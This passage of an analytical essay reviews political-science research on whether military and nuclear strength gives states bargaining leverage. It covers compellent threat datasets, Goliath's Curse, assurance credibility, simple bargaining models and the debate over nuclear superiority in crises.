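With one state on each side, these equations imply that the odds depend on each state's multiplier divided by its cost of effort. A state whose effort is twice as effective wins two wars in three if effort costs both sides the same. If effort also costs it twice as much, perhaps because its voters object, it wins only half. In the model, strong states can therefore lose because they don't try hard enough.

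As in Fearon's model of war, a stronger state asks for more and runs the same risk of war.

Coalitions complicate this, because an ally can leave the fighting to its partners. Suppose two allies could each supply 100 units of effective effort against an opponent that supplies 100. Adding up their capabilities gives them a 67% chance of winning. If each holds back 40 units in the hope that the other will make up the difference, the chance falls to 55%. In *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), the published version of the model, Kenkel and Ramsay conclude that free riding and competition between partners make a coalition less powerful than the sum of its members. Any capability ratio that adds allies together may therefore overstate a coalition's power, and so may Reiter and Stam's measure of allied capability.

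The model's results on capability changed between the two versions. In 2016, using 2,295 disputes from 1816 to 2001, Kenkel and Ramsay found no discernible effect of states' economic or political characteristics on their ability and willingness to fight. In the 2025 article, they found that demographic and economic characteristics are the most important determinants of military effectiveness, with smaller roles for regime type and geopolitics. The later article is peer-reviewed, so it deserves more weight, and the 2016 slides had already listed trying different variables among the next steps. Still, the conclusion is less secure than the model's elegance suggests, because it can reverse when the specification changes.

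The data also limit what the model can test. In the 2016 version, Kenkel and Ramsay used whether each dispute became a war and who won the wars, but they had no record of the terms on which the other disputes ended. The estimates can show that population and output help explain escalation and victory, but the link from better odds to better terms comes from the theory. The model accounts for selection from disputes into wars, but the sample includes only recorded disputes, so it would still omit the 90 quiet concessions in the example above.

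The estimated model can simulate past conflicts with one condition changed. Kenkel and Ramsay used it to examine the claim that earlier American entry would have made a substantial difference in both world wars, even if the allies had then reduced their own effort. The simulations make the claim plausible, according to *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, PoliSciData's summary of the article. Nobody can check this result against events, so its reliability depends on the assumptions about how the allies would have cut back.

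Wolford (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about deterrence from theory alone. When war becomes more attractive to the great power that leads a coalition, deterrence improves, but the partners also do less. Whether a more capable coalition deters better depends on how much the great power dominates it.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, also estimates a model and finds that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful, partly because they discourage potential opponents from starting disputes. A study limited to disputes would miss this deterrent effect, just as it misses the concessions that states win through strength without making a threat.

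### Estimating what a war would cost

The bargaining range depends on the costs of war as well as the odds of victory. Carroll and Kenkel's DOE score forecasts outcomes, and *Predicting the costs of war* adds a companion measure, Dispute Casualty Expectations. The paper trains several machine-learning models to predict the battle deaths of every country that took part in a fatal dispute or interstate war between 1816 and 2007.

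The best model was a random forest, which performed 25% better than a null model (a forecast that ignores the differences between cases) and 9% better than a linear model with the same predictors. If both figures are reductions in the same error, the linear model alone was about 18% better than the null model, so most of the gain came from the predictors rather than the machine learning. The author then applied the random forest to every pair of states from 1816 to 2007, including those that never fought.

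In principle, a researcher can now combine the odds from one forecast with the battle deaths from the other to calculate a bargaining range for any pair of states. They would first have to convert deaths into a share of the prize, at a rate that depends on what is at stake. A count of battle deaths also leaves out money, destroyed cities and lost trade.

The random forest also has a selection problem, because it was trained on conflicts that governments chose to fight or stumbled into. Governments had most reason to avoid the wars they expected to be worst, so the forecasts are probably too low for the pairs of states that would have fought those wars. If so, the calculated bargaining range will be too narrow where fear of war did most to keep the peace.

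## Explicit demands and what was conceded

In many militarized disputes, such as when border guards exchange fire or an aircraft strays across a frontier, neither government demands anything of the other, so these disputes reveal little about leverage. Sechser (2011) therefore collected 210 explicit demands backed by threats of force in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. Even with generous matching, only 7% of the militarized disputes and 27% of the international crises from those years correspond to one of his cases.

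### The 210 threats

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats meant to preserve the existing situation, which deter, from threats meant to change it, which compel. Sechser includes only the second kind, and a case has to meet three conditions:

- The challenger demands a material change. Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea is left out because American troops had not yet crossed.
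- The challenger threatens future military action, either in words or through manoeuvres that accompany the demand. Threats between states already at war don't count.
- One state makes the threat to another. Threats against rebels or terrorist groups don't count.

The first condition also excludes demands to accept something the challenger has already taken. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and warning each other to drop their claims. Either could have complied by doing nothing, so Sechser treats the warnings as deterrence. Under this rule, coders don't have to decide whose claim is rightful.

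Sechser's dataset includes threats that the challenger may have expected, or even wanted, the target to refuse. Excluding them would mean using knowledge that the target lacked at the time. Including them is sensible, but it probably lowers the measured success rate of strong states, which are best able to issue an ultimatum as a pretext for war.

Coders record full compliance if the target accepted the main substance of the demands, partial compliance if it accepted some of them, and no compliance otherwise. Compliance counts only if the target acted because of the threat. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but the American threat of force had faded by then, so the case is coded as a failure. Coders use a separate variable to record what the challenger later took by force.

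Challengers obtained full compliance in 87 of the 210 cases.

| Threats | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger outspent the target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger did not | 47 | 60% |
| Challenger mobilized or made a show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Challenger did neither | 48 | 13% |

States that outspent their targets did 23 percentage points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 39. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise about four times in a thousand. Huth found the opposite for deterrence, where stronger local and mobilizable forces helped the defender. Nuclear-armed challengers did worse still against targets without nuclear weapons.

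The gap is less reliable than the significance test suggests. Japan made a long series of demands on China in the 1930s, and the data count each new threat as a separate case. If outcomes within such a campaign tend to be alike, the data contain fewer than 210 independent cases. The comparison also treats a challenger that spends 5% more than its target the same as one that spends 50 times more. The challenger had the higher CINC score in 68% of the pairs of states, but Sechser reports success rates only by military spending.

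Weaker challengers also choose when to make threats. In 1922 Turkey demanded that British, French and Italian forces leave territory it claimed. All three countries were richer, but Turkey had just beaten the Greek army nearby, and the three were reluctant to fight another war. Total military spending doesn't measure either of these advantages. Many of the 47 threats from weaker challengers probably came from states with a similar advantage, since a weak state without one would have little reason to make a threat.

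Counting only full compliance as success is also misleading, because a strong state that demands a province and gets half of it then fails, while a weak state that gets the border post it demanded succeeds.

### Goliath's Curse

In most of these cases the challenger was considerably stronger, and in most it failed. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes these failures to the damage that yielding does to a target's reputation. A state that gives in loses what was demanded and may also show the challenger that it is easy to coerce. If the challenger understands this damage, it can compensate with a smaller demand or a side payment, and even a target worried about its reputation will then yield. Sechser argues that military strength makes a challenger more likely to underestimate the damage and offer too little.

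Sechser uses a model of two successive crises to show how the cost arises. The target is either tough, meaning that war costs it little, or weak, meaning that war costs it more, and only the target knows which. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost a tough target 0.1 and a weak one 0.3. In a single crisis, a tough target would concede up to 0.6 to avoid war, and a weak one up to 0.8.

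Suppose a second dispute may follow, and that its prize is worth half as much as the first because it would come later and might never come at all. If a weak target yields now, the challenger learns that it is weak and will demand 0.8 next time. If it fights, the challenger will think it is tough and demand only 0.6. Fighting therefore lets the target keep another 0.2 of the second prize, which is worth 0.1 today, so it will concede no more than 0.7 in the first dispute.

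In this model the challenger anticipates the second crisis and demands 0.7, which the target would concede. A challenger that overlooked the second crisis would demand 0.8 and end up at war. The possibility of future crises therefore lowers the challenger's demand but doesn't cause the curse, which depends on the further claim that strong challengers misjudge the reputation cost.

Sechser illustrates the argument with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Soviet negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would concede, at one point using a map to ask repeatedly whether the Finns might give up this or that island. The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate. Stalin softened his demands several times but never enough, and he turned down Finnish counteroffers, apparently convinced that such a small country would not dare to fight.

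Finland had good reason to expect more demands. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases under similar pressure that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer. Sechser (2022), in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, draws a parallel with Ukraine, where Russia also invaded after a campaign of threats failed.

But Stalin also expected to win easily, and he was badly wrong. If he had understood how well the Finns would fight, he might have accepted a smaller concession without considering their reputation. The case therefore fits both Goliath's Curse and a simple overestimate of Soviet military strength.

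Another objection is theoretical. Fighting may improve a target's reputation, but it uses up soldiers and weapons it would need to resist the next demand. If the losses would be heavy enough, yielding to one challenger could leave a state better able to resist another. The benefit of resisting then depends on how many potential enemies the target has and how quickly it can replace its losses.

A broader study by Sechser in 2016 found that targets were more likely to resist challengers that were nearby, had attacked them before or could project power over long distances. All three traits make further demands more likely. Some should also make the present threat more believable and so encourage targets to yield, which makes the finding stronger evidence that targets resist because they fear further demands. However, the study did not measure what targets feared.

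### Threats that cost too little

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offers a different explanation in her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*. Since the later years of the Cold War, the United States has made force easier to use by relying on volunteers, contractors, precision weapons, drones and allies, and by borrowing to pay for wars. Chamberlain argues that this has weakened American threats. A target can infer determination from a threat that is difficult or risky to carry out, because only a determined government would make it. But a half-hearted government might also threaten force when force is easy to use.

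Chamberlain finds that American compellent threats succeeded in 6 of 11 cases during the Cold War and in 2 of 8 afterwards, or 55% against 25%. A difference of this size between such small groups would arise by chance about one time in five. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear attack to end the Korean War. He gave the message to the Indian prime minister, who denied passing it on, and China made no concession that it had not already agreed to.
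- In 1970, Syria's tanks withdrew from Jordan after the United States sent warships to the Mediterranean. The ships were there to keep the Soviet Union out, and what stopped the tanks was mechanical breakdown and Jordanian resistance.
- In 1972, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after heavy American bombing. It had accepted virtually the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had to carry out its threat to get the signature.

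Without these cases, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later rate. Sechser grants that all three are ambiguous. But a decline that depends on how they are classified is weak evidence for any theory. The recount also weakens the case made in *Contra Schelling*, which argues that coercion by dominant powers has become less effective in the present era, though 19 American cases are not enough to settle a claim about dominant powers in general.

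Sechser also finds the logic of *Cheap Threats* odd. If the United States could use force with little sacrifice, its opponents should expect it to keep fighting until it won. In Chamberlain's own case studies, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected some bombing but doubted that the Americans would keep fighting beyond that. Sechser concludes that force still required too much sacrifice. Bombing required little, but occupying a country required a great deal, and opponents could see that the United States wanted to avoid it. In Gaddafi's case, President Obama said publicly in 2011 that he would not send ground troops to Libya.

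The figures on shows of force give some support to the general idea of costly signals. Threats that came with mobilizations or conspicuous manoeuvres succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 13% for threats without them. But moving troops to a border also improves the challenger's ability to attack quickly, so the difference could come from the signal, the stronger position or both.

### Promises of restraint

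A coercive threat includes a promise not to attack if the target complies. "Leave the island or we will attack" gives the target a reason to leave only if it believes that leaving will prevent the attack. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, because a strong state can easily make another demand later. For its promise to be believed, the state needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving states alone after they comply.

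In Sechser's theory in Goliath's Curse, the target resists so that the challenger will think it tough and demand less next time. Cebul and colleagues think the target may instead expect the challenger to keep pressing whatever the target does. Conceding would then gain it nothing, so it holds on to what it has for as long as it can.

In 2002 and 2003, for example, the Bush administration demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. Libya's Gaddafi, by contrast, sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and in 2003 he agreed to dismantle his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government, which probably made later assurances harder to believe.

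A challenger has to threaten punishment if the target refuses and promise to withhold it if the target complies. The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the conflict between these two messages the assurance dilemma. Steps that make punishment look certain after a refusal can also make it look certain after compliance. For example, a large army massed on a border is persuasive evidence that the challenger will attack, but it doesn't show that the challenger would withdraw the army in return for a concession.

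Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in a survey experiment with 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refused, China would pressure American forces in the East China Sea. The researchers randomly varied which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or pressed Vietnam for more.

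Respondents then rated how likely China was to act if the United States refused, how likely it was to act even if the United States gave in, and how firmly the United States should resist. The table shows the average changes, not adjusted for respondents' other characteristics.

| Change in the scenario | Belief in the threat (5-point scale) | Belief in the assurance (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
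|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | about 0 | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Military superiority made China's assurances less believable, as the theory predicts. But it raised belief in the threat by about twice as much as it lowered belief in the assurances, and on balance respondents became more willing to concede. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power undermines assurances, but not the idea that strength makes coercion fail. A record of restraint reduced resistance more than military superiority did, without weakening the threat.

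Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could sometimes make concessions less likely. Their typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat more credible. If a threat is already almost certain to be carried out, extra power can add little to its credibility but may still make the assurance less credible. That could be true of American threats against small states, but they did not test it. The respondents were also ordinary citizens of a superpower considering islands that another country controlled. A cabinet that fears for its country's survival might give assurances much more weight.

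### How demands grow with strength

Goliath's Curse, cheap threats and weak assurances all try to explain why strong states' threats often fail. But strength may still bring leverage when the success rate is low, because a state with better odds of winning a war may demand more and run the same risk of refusal, as in Kenkel and Ramsay's model.

A simple version of the bargaining model makes the point exactly. The target holds a prize worth 1, and the challenger demands a share x. If the target refuses, they fight, and the challenger wins with probability p at a cost of c. War costs the target an amount t, which only the target knows. The challenger believes that t could be anything from 0 to C, with every value equally likely, and finds its best demand as follows:

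1. The target keeps 1 − x if it yields and can expect 1 − p − t if it fights. It yields if t is at least x − p.
2. The chance that it yields is therefore 1 − (x − p)/C.
3. The challenger gets x if the target yields and p − c on average if it doesn't. Its average payoff is [1 − (x − p)/C] × x + [(x − p)/C] × (p − c).
4. This payoff is highest when x = p + (C − c)/2.
5. With that demand, the chance of acceptance is (C + c)/2C.

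The challenger's probability of victory, p, affects its best demand but not the chance that the target accepts that demand. When p rises by 0.3, every target will concede 0.3 more, so the challenger asks for 0.3 more and the same proportion of targets refuse.

The table works through four cases. The average payoff includes the cases that end in war.

| Case | p | c | C | Best demand | Acceptance | Average payoff |
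|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 62.5% | 0.56 |
| Better odds, same costs | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 62.5% | 0.86 |
| Better odds, and war hurts the target more and the challenger less | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.975 | 54% | 0.83 |
| Near-certain victory, same costs | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 87.5% | 0.98 |

From the first row to the second, the challenger's average payoff rises by more than half, but its success rate does not change. Success rates alone therefore cannot measure leverage, because a researcher who recorded only whether threats succeeded would conclude that the odds of victory made no difference.

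In the third row, the challenger succeeds less often than at even odds but gains far more. Sechser predicts this result because he assumes that a stronger challenger suffers less in a war and inflicts more. A failed threat then harms it less, so it is willing to risk a larger demand. Sechser also finds that p by itself has no effect on the chance of failure.

Sechser's model also differs from this one in having only two types of target and allowing a second crisis. Neither difference is needed for the prediction, because the third row produces the same decline with a whole range of targets and a single crisis. With the costs from the two-crisis example and a cost of 0.2 to the challenger, his formula puts the chance of failure in the first crisis at 8%. If greater power raises the costs to both types of target by half and halves the challenger's cost, the chance rises to 15%. If power raises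 only p, the chance stays at 8%.

Which assumption is better depends on where the strength comes from. More accurate weapons may reduce the challenger's losses as well as improve its odds, while a larger conscript army could improve its odds without reducing its losses. The argument about losses also gives another reason why threats might fail more often when a state can use force with few losses. Such a state can demand a lot, so its targets may refuse even if everyone believes the threat.

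The result no longer holds in the fourth row, where the formula gives a best demand of 1.10, because a state can't demand more than the whole prize. With these costs, the challenger demands the whole prize once p passes 0.85, and from then on extra strength raises its success rate. An overwhelmingly strong state should therefore succeed more often, unless it adds new demands. For example, a government that could easily obtain a border province might also ask for a change of regime.

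Other researchers have argued that powerful states do demand too much. In his review of Chamberlain's book, Sechser lists Michael Allen and Benjamin Fordham among them, along with Phil Haun, who finds that the United States often demands regime change or valuable home territory. In the model, though, a demand is too large only if a smaller one would have brought the challenger more on average, so a refusal doesn't prove that the challenger asked for too much. At even odds, the challenger could guarantee acceptance by asking for 0.5, but it would do better on average by asking for 0.65 and running a 37.5% risk of war.

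The same reasoning affects what can be inferred about a target from a successful threat. Suppose the challenger faces a weak or tough target, as in the earlier example, in a single crisis, with even odds of winning a war and a cost of war to the challenger of 0.2. If the challenger thinks there is a 30% chance that the target is tough, its best demand is 0.8, which succeeds 70% of the time. If it thinks the chance is 50%, its best demand is 0.6, which both types of target accept. Threats against states with a reputation for toughness may therefore succeed more often, because the challenger demands less from them.

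None of this explains the low success rates in the data very well. In the uniform-cost model, the best demand always has at least a 50% chance of acceptance, but the stronger challengers in Sechser's data succeeded only 36% of the time. Part of the difference may come from counting partial compliance as failure, and part from ultimatums that the challenger wanted the target to reject. A different spread of target costs would also change the 50% minimum. But strong states may also misjudge their targets, as Goliath's Curse supposes, and demand more than is good for them.

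### What the settlements contained

Measuring leverage directly would require knowing how much each target gave up. Sechser's data record what the challenger wanted (territory in 59% of cases, policy in 47%) but not how much was at stake. Other researchers have collected data on the terms of wars, territorial disputes and peaceful claims.

In *Negotiating the Terms of Settlement* (1998), Suzanne Werner studies the terms on which wars end, considering both what the belligerents were fighting for and their bargaining leverage. Their aims matter because a strong state with modest aims may accept modest terms. After defeating Austria in 1866, Bismarck chose not to take land from Austria itself, partly to reassure the other powers. Prussia had won decisively and gained control of northern Germany, but it would seem to have had little leverage if judged only by the Austrian land it took.

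In a study of how long peace lasts, published the following year, Werner found that former enemies were more likely to return to war if their relative capabilities had changed since the settlement. This is indirect evidence that strength affects the terms of a settlement, because if it didn't, a change in the balance of power would give neither side a reason to reopen them. The finding doesn't show how much more the stronger side gets.

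Paul Huth and Todd Allee come closer to measuring concessions in *The Democratic Peace and Territorial Conflict in the Twentieth Century* (2002). They followed 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995 through challenges, negotiations and military escalation, and recorded whether governments offered concessions in the talks. Their data include bargaining that never produced a military threat and concessions that fell short of the full demand. But the categories are broad, so offers of 30% and 45% of a disputed area could fall into the same one.

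The Issue Correlates of War project, led by Paul Hensel and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, includes more peaceful cases. It records claims to territory, maritime zones and rivers from the time a government's official representatives make them, whether or not anyone threatens force. It then tracks attempts to settle each claim, including bilateral talks, mediation and arbitration. The data can therefore include a weak state that hands over a disputed island after a few meetings, which a list of crises would omit. Claims that a government never makes because it expects to lose are still missing.

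These studies make it possible to look for gains outside wars and crises, but they leave uncertain whether states with better capability ratios gained more, and how much more. The best evidence that the ratio affects terms is indirect. It comes from Werner's finding on renewed wars and Danilovic's finding that the balance of power was most strongly associated with compromise.

A better estimate would need to include what each side already held and the value of what changed hands, both of which are hard to measure. Area alone doesn't show that value. For example, the Hankö peninsula, where Stalin wanted a naval base in 1939, was a tiny part of Finland, but it stood at the entrance to the Gulf of Finland.

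## Crises under nuclear superiority

Nuclear crises are the closest thing on record to a test of whether a large lead in one decisive technology helps a state get its way. One side may have thousands of warheads while the other has a few dozen or none, and both governments usually know it. Some political scientists find that this advantage helps states win crises, while others find that it does almost nothing for a state that wants to change the status quo.

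### Arsenals and crisis victories

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal's *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) used the International Crisis Behavior data to test whether simply having nuclear weapons helps a state in a crisis. Downes and Glaser's *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024) counts 79 pairs of states in 36 crises with at least one nuclear-armed participant. Nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail when their opponent had no nuclear weapons. When both sides had them, the advantage shrank or disappeared.

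Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested whether the state with the larger arsenal won, using only crises between nuclear-armed states. He took 20 such crises from the same source, for 52 observations, and counted a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent. Superior states achieved their basic goals 53% of the time and inferior states 15% of the time. The gap remained in a probit model that controlled for conventional strength, the stakes, and whether a state could retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely to succeed. The 2013 percentages give a ratio of only about 3.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model.

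Kroenig argues that extra warheads can matter even when each side can devastate the other. His argument builds on the theory of brinkmanship, in which neither government would start a nuclear war on purpose, but each can take steps that raise the risk of one. The crisis ends when one side finds the risk too high. Kroenig expects the state with more warheads to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can tolerate more risk and should outlast its opponent.

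In a simple model, a state gains V if it prevails, loses C in a nuclear war and gets nothing if it backs down. It will accept a risk of war r as long as (1 − r)V is greater than rC, so the highest risk it will run is V/(V + C). In the table, state A has the larger arsenal and would therefore lose less in a nuclear war.

| Situation | Value of the prize (A, B) | Loss in a nuclear war (A, B) | Highest risk accepted (A, B) |
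|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 10, 10 | 90, 190 | 10%, 5% |
| B cares more | 10, 30 | 90, 190 | 10%, 14% |
| Both would be devastated | 10, 10 | 990, 1,090 | 1.0%, 0.9% |

Kroenig's argument works in the first row. In the second, B's greater interest in the prize outweighs A's advantage. The third row illustrates Charles Glaser's objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book. A would still lose 100 less than B, as in the first row, but that hardly matters when both losses are far larger than the prize. Kroenig measures the damage in cities destroyed and people killed, and thinks the difference still counts. They disagree about whether a government that expects to lose 50 cities would bargain more boldly than one that expects to lose 100. Nobody has fought such a war, so the only evidence is how leaders behaved in crises.

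### Threats from nuclear-armed states

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) used Sechser's data on more than 200 compellent threats and found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others. Of 50 threats by nuclear-armed states, 10 succeeded. Their 2017 book found that having a larger arsenal than a nuclear-armed target didn't help either. Its chapter *Standoffs* adds that leaders often passed up chances to use their arsenals as leverage, even when this risked political defeat.

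Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that coercive nuclear threats lack credibility. Nuclear weapons cannot seize and hold a province, and a nuclear-armed state usually has conventional forces that can, so the target has little reason to expect a nuclear attack. Punishing the target with nuclear weapons would also bring an enormous international backlash, which the issue is rarely important enough to justify. They accept that a nuclear threat could work if the stakes were extremely high or the challenger's conventional forces were too weak, but consider such cases very rare.

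Kroenig (2013) criticised these results in a blog post. He pointed out that nuclear weapons significantly reduced a challenger's chance of success in 10 of 29 models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's online appendix. By his count, conventional superiority did the same in 7 models, although a reader who checked the appendix found only 1 out of 69. Kroenig thought it absurd that weakness would help a state coerce others, and concluded that the data must favour weak states. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that weak states have good reasons to resist powerful challengers, including their reputations and domestic politics.

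The finding could make sense if stronger challengers demand more. In the bargaining model, a state with better odds of victory may ask for a larger concession and be refused just as often as a weaker one. But this explanation also weakens the conclusion Sechser and Fuhrmann drew from the data. If a stronger army can give a state leverage without raising its success rate, nuclear leverage can also exist without showing up in success rates.

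### Why the studies disagree

Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann argued about Kroenig's numbers in a series of blog posts in late March 2013. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) objected in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II* that superior states won only about half the time. Kroenig (2013) replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* that inferior states won far less often, which is possible because in many crises neither side achieved its goals. He is right that how the two rates compare matters more than how high either one is.

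Their objection about sample size is harder to answer. The 52 observations count each of 26 pairs of opponents twice, once from each side, and some pairs belong to the same crisis. If the observations were independent, a gap as large as Kroenig's would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Kroenig defends counting each side separately as standard practice, since both sides or neither may achieve their goals, and says the pattern is just as clear when one counts crises instead. At least one superior state succeeded in 55% of the 20 crises, and at least one inferior state succeeded in 20%.

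That is 11 crises against 4. If no crisis had successful states on both sides, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. If some crises appear in both counts, the evidence is somewhat stronger. The pattern still favours Kroenig, but much less decisively than the 52 observations suggest.

Sechser and Fuhrmann showed that the effect of superiority loses statistical significance if each state's arsenal includes those of its formal allies. Kroenig objects that this would credit Britain with American warheads in the Suez Crisis of 1956, when the United States was pressing Britain to withdraw. He instead dropped every state with a nuclear-armed patron, and his result held. That seems the better test, although it shrinks an already small sample.

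Others have found the result fragile for different reasons. Higgins, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reran the analysis and called the finding "extremely unrobust" to reasonable changes in coding and modelling. The replication suggests that crisis outcomes are better explained by whether a state could be sure of retaliating after a first strike. David Logan questioned the use of warhead totals, because warheads in storage cannot be fired at short notice. In one year, the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads, but analysts thought barely half were loaded on delivery vehicles. According to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, Logan re-estimated Kroenig's models to account for this and found no significant effect of superiority on crisis outcomes.

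Kroenig and his critics also disagree about which episodes belong in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann count demands to change the status quo (compellence), while Kroenig counts all serious confrontations between nuclear-armed states, including those in which one side was only trying to deter the other. He notes that compellence and deterrence are hard to separate. The American demand in the Cuban Missile Crisis was compellence if the status quo already included Soviet missiles in Cuba, and deterrence if the status quo was the situation just before they arrived.

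A more basic problem is that most of the cases contain no nuclear threat of any kind. Downes and Glaser checked all three datasets.

| Study | Cases | Main finding | Cases with a nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises | Nuclear monopoly helps | 6% |
| Kroenig | 52 observations in 20 crises | A larger arsenal helps | 17% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 50 threats by nuclear states | No advantage in compellence | 12% |

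Researchers have treated the 1964 American and Belgian operation to rescue hostages in the Congo as a nuclear crisis. According to a Stimson Center commentary, the argument about nuclear superiority depends on a few key cases, which do not include the Congo or Angola. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that nuclear crises work in several different ways, so it is unsurprising that results vary with the choice of cases and models.

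Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig would answer that a nuclear state doesn't need to mention its weapons because its opponent always takes them into account. This is plausible, but it leaves their results open to Fearon's selection effect, because inferior states that were too frightened by the nuclear balance would have stayed out of the crises in the data. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin made a similar argument in *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority* (2023). They expect states with small arsenals to enter a crisis only when they care strongly about the issue, which makes their threats more credible than those of a large nuclear power with little at stake.

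### The ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser's *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (June 2026) argues that both camps have neglected this selection. It covers only cases in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused. The January 2024 draft lists ten such threats since 1945.

| Year | Who threatened whom | Demand | Type | Success |
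|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
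| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Selection | No |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union, China | Resume border talks | Selection | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | End support for terrorists | Selection | No |

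In a surprise case, the target enters the conflict without expecting a nuclear threat. The nuclear balance could not have kept it out, so an opponent's large nuclear advantage should make it more likely to yield. In a selection case, the target knows that the crisis might turn nuclear and chooses to stay in. The less committed states have already dropped out, and those that remain are roughly matched in their combination of interests and strength. Downes and Glaser therefore expect the pre-crisis nuclear balance to be of little use in predicting who will win. The outcome should depend on signals during the crisis that show how much each side cares. Fearon went further and expected the more committed defender's warnings to fail more often, but Downes and Glaser think that two committed opponents should be about evenly matched.

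Surprise threats succeeded in 2 of 4 cases and selection threats in 1 of 6. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about half the time. The difference also depends on Cuba, which Downes and Glaser count as a surprise case though it had elements of both types. If Cuba counts as a selection case, the success rates are almost the same, at 1 in 3 for surprise threats and 2 in 7 for selection threats. Any support for the theory has to come from the details of the cases.

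Japan in 1945 is the clearest surprise, because its leaders didn't know that the atomic bomb existed. After Hiroshima, President Truman threatened more attacks unless Japan surrendered, and nine days later it did. But the Soviet Union had invaded Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, and historians still argue about whether the bombs or the invasion mattered more. The Soviet surprise at Suez failed, as the theory predicts when the challenger has no usable advantage. The Soviet Union could not yet strike Britain or France with the "rocket weapons" it mentioned, and British leaders did not seem overly concerned. American economic pressure ended the operation.

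In Cuba, Khrushchev had expected to install the missiles before Washington noticed. When they were discovered, he faced a nuclear crisis he had thought he could avoid, against an opponent with overwhelming nuclear and conventional superiority. He withdrew the missiles, but news that American forces had gone to their second-highest level of alert reached Moscow too late to affect his initial decision. He feared that an invasion of Cuba would lead to nuclear war. Kennedy feared the same escalation, and he publicly promised not to invade and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Coding the outcome as a "success" leaves out how much the stronger side conceded. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, re-examined Cuba and three other crises and found that leaders on the superior side did not feel that their advantage gave them leverage.

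The Sino-Soviet crisis is the best comparison, because the Soviet Union made two threats over the same demand within a few months. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island, despite the Soviet Union's far larger arsenal. Mao thought the border was too minor an issue for either side to risk a serious crisis. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China still refused to resume talks. In August, Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real facilities. Chinese leaders learned of this, ordered evacuations from the big cities and agreed in October to talks without preconditions.

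Soviet nuclear superiority was about the same in August as in June, so it cannot explain by itself why the second threat worked. Downes and Glaser conclude that the August signals convinced Mao that Moscow cared about the issue, and that he gave weight to the nuclear balance only after that. But the Soviet gain was small. China made no concessions in the talks, and Sechser and Fuhrmann call the success "feeble." China may also have wanted better relations with the United States, which was then seeking to normalize them.

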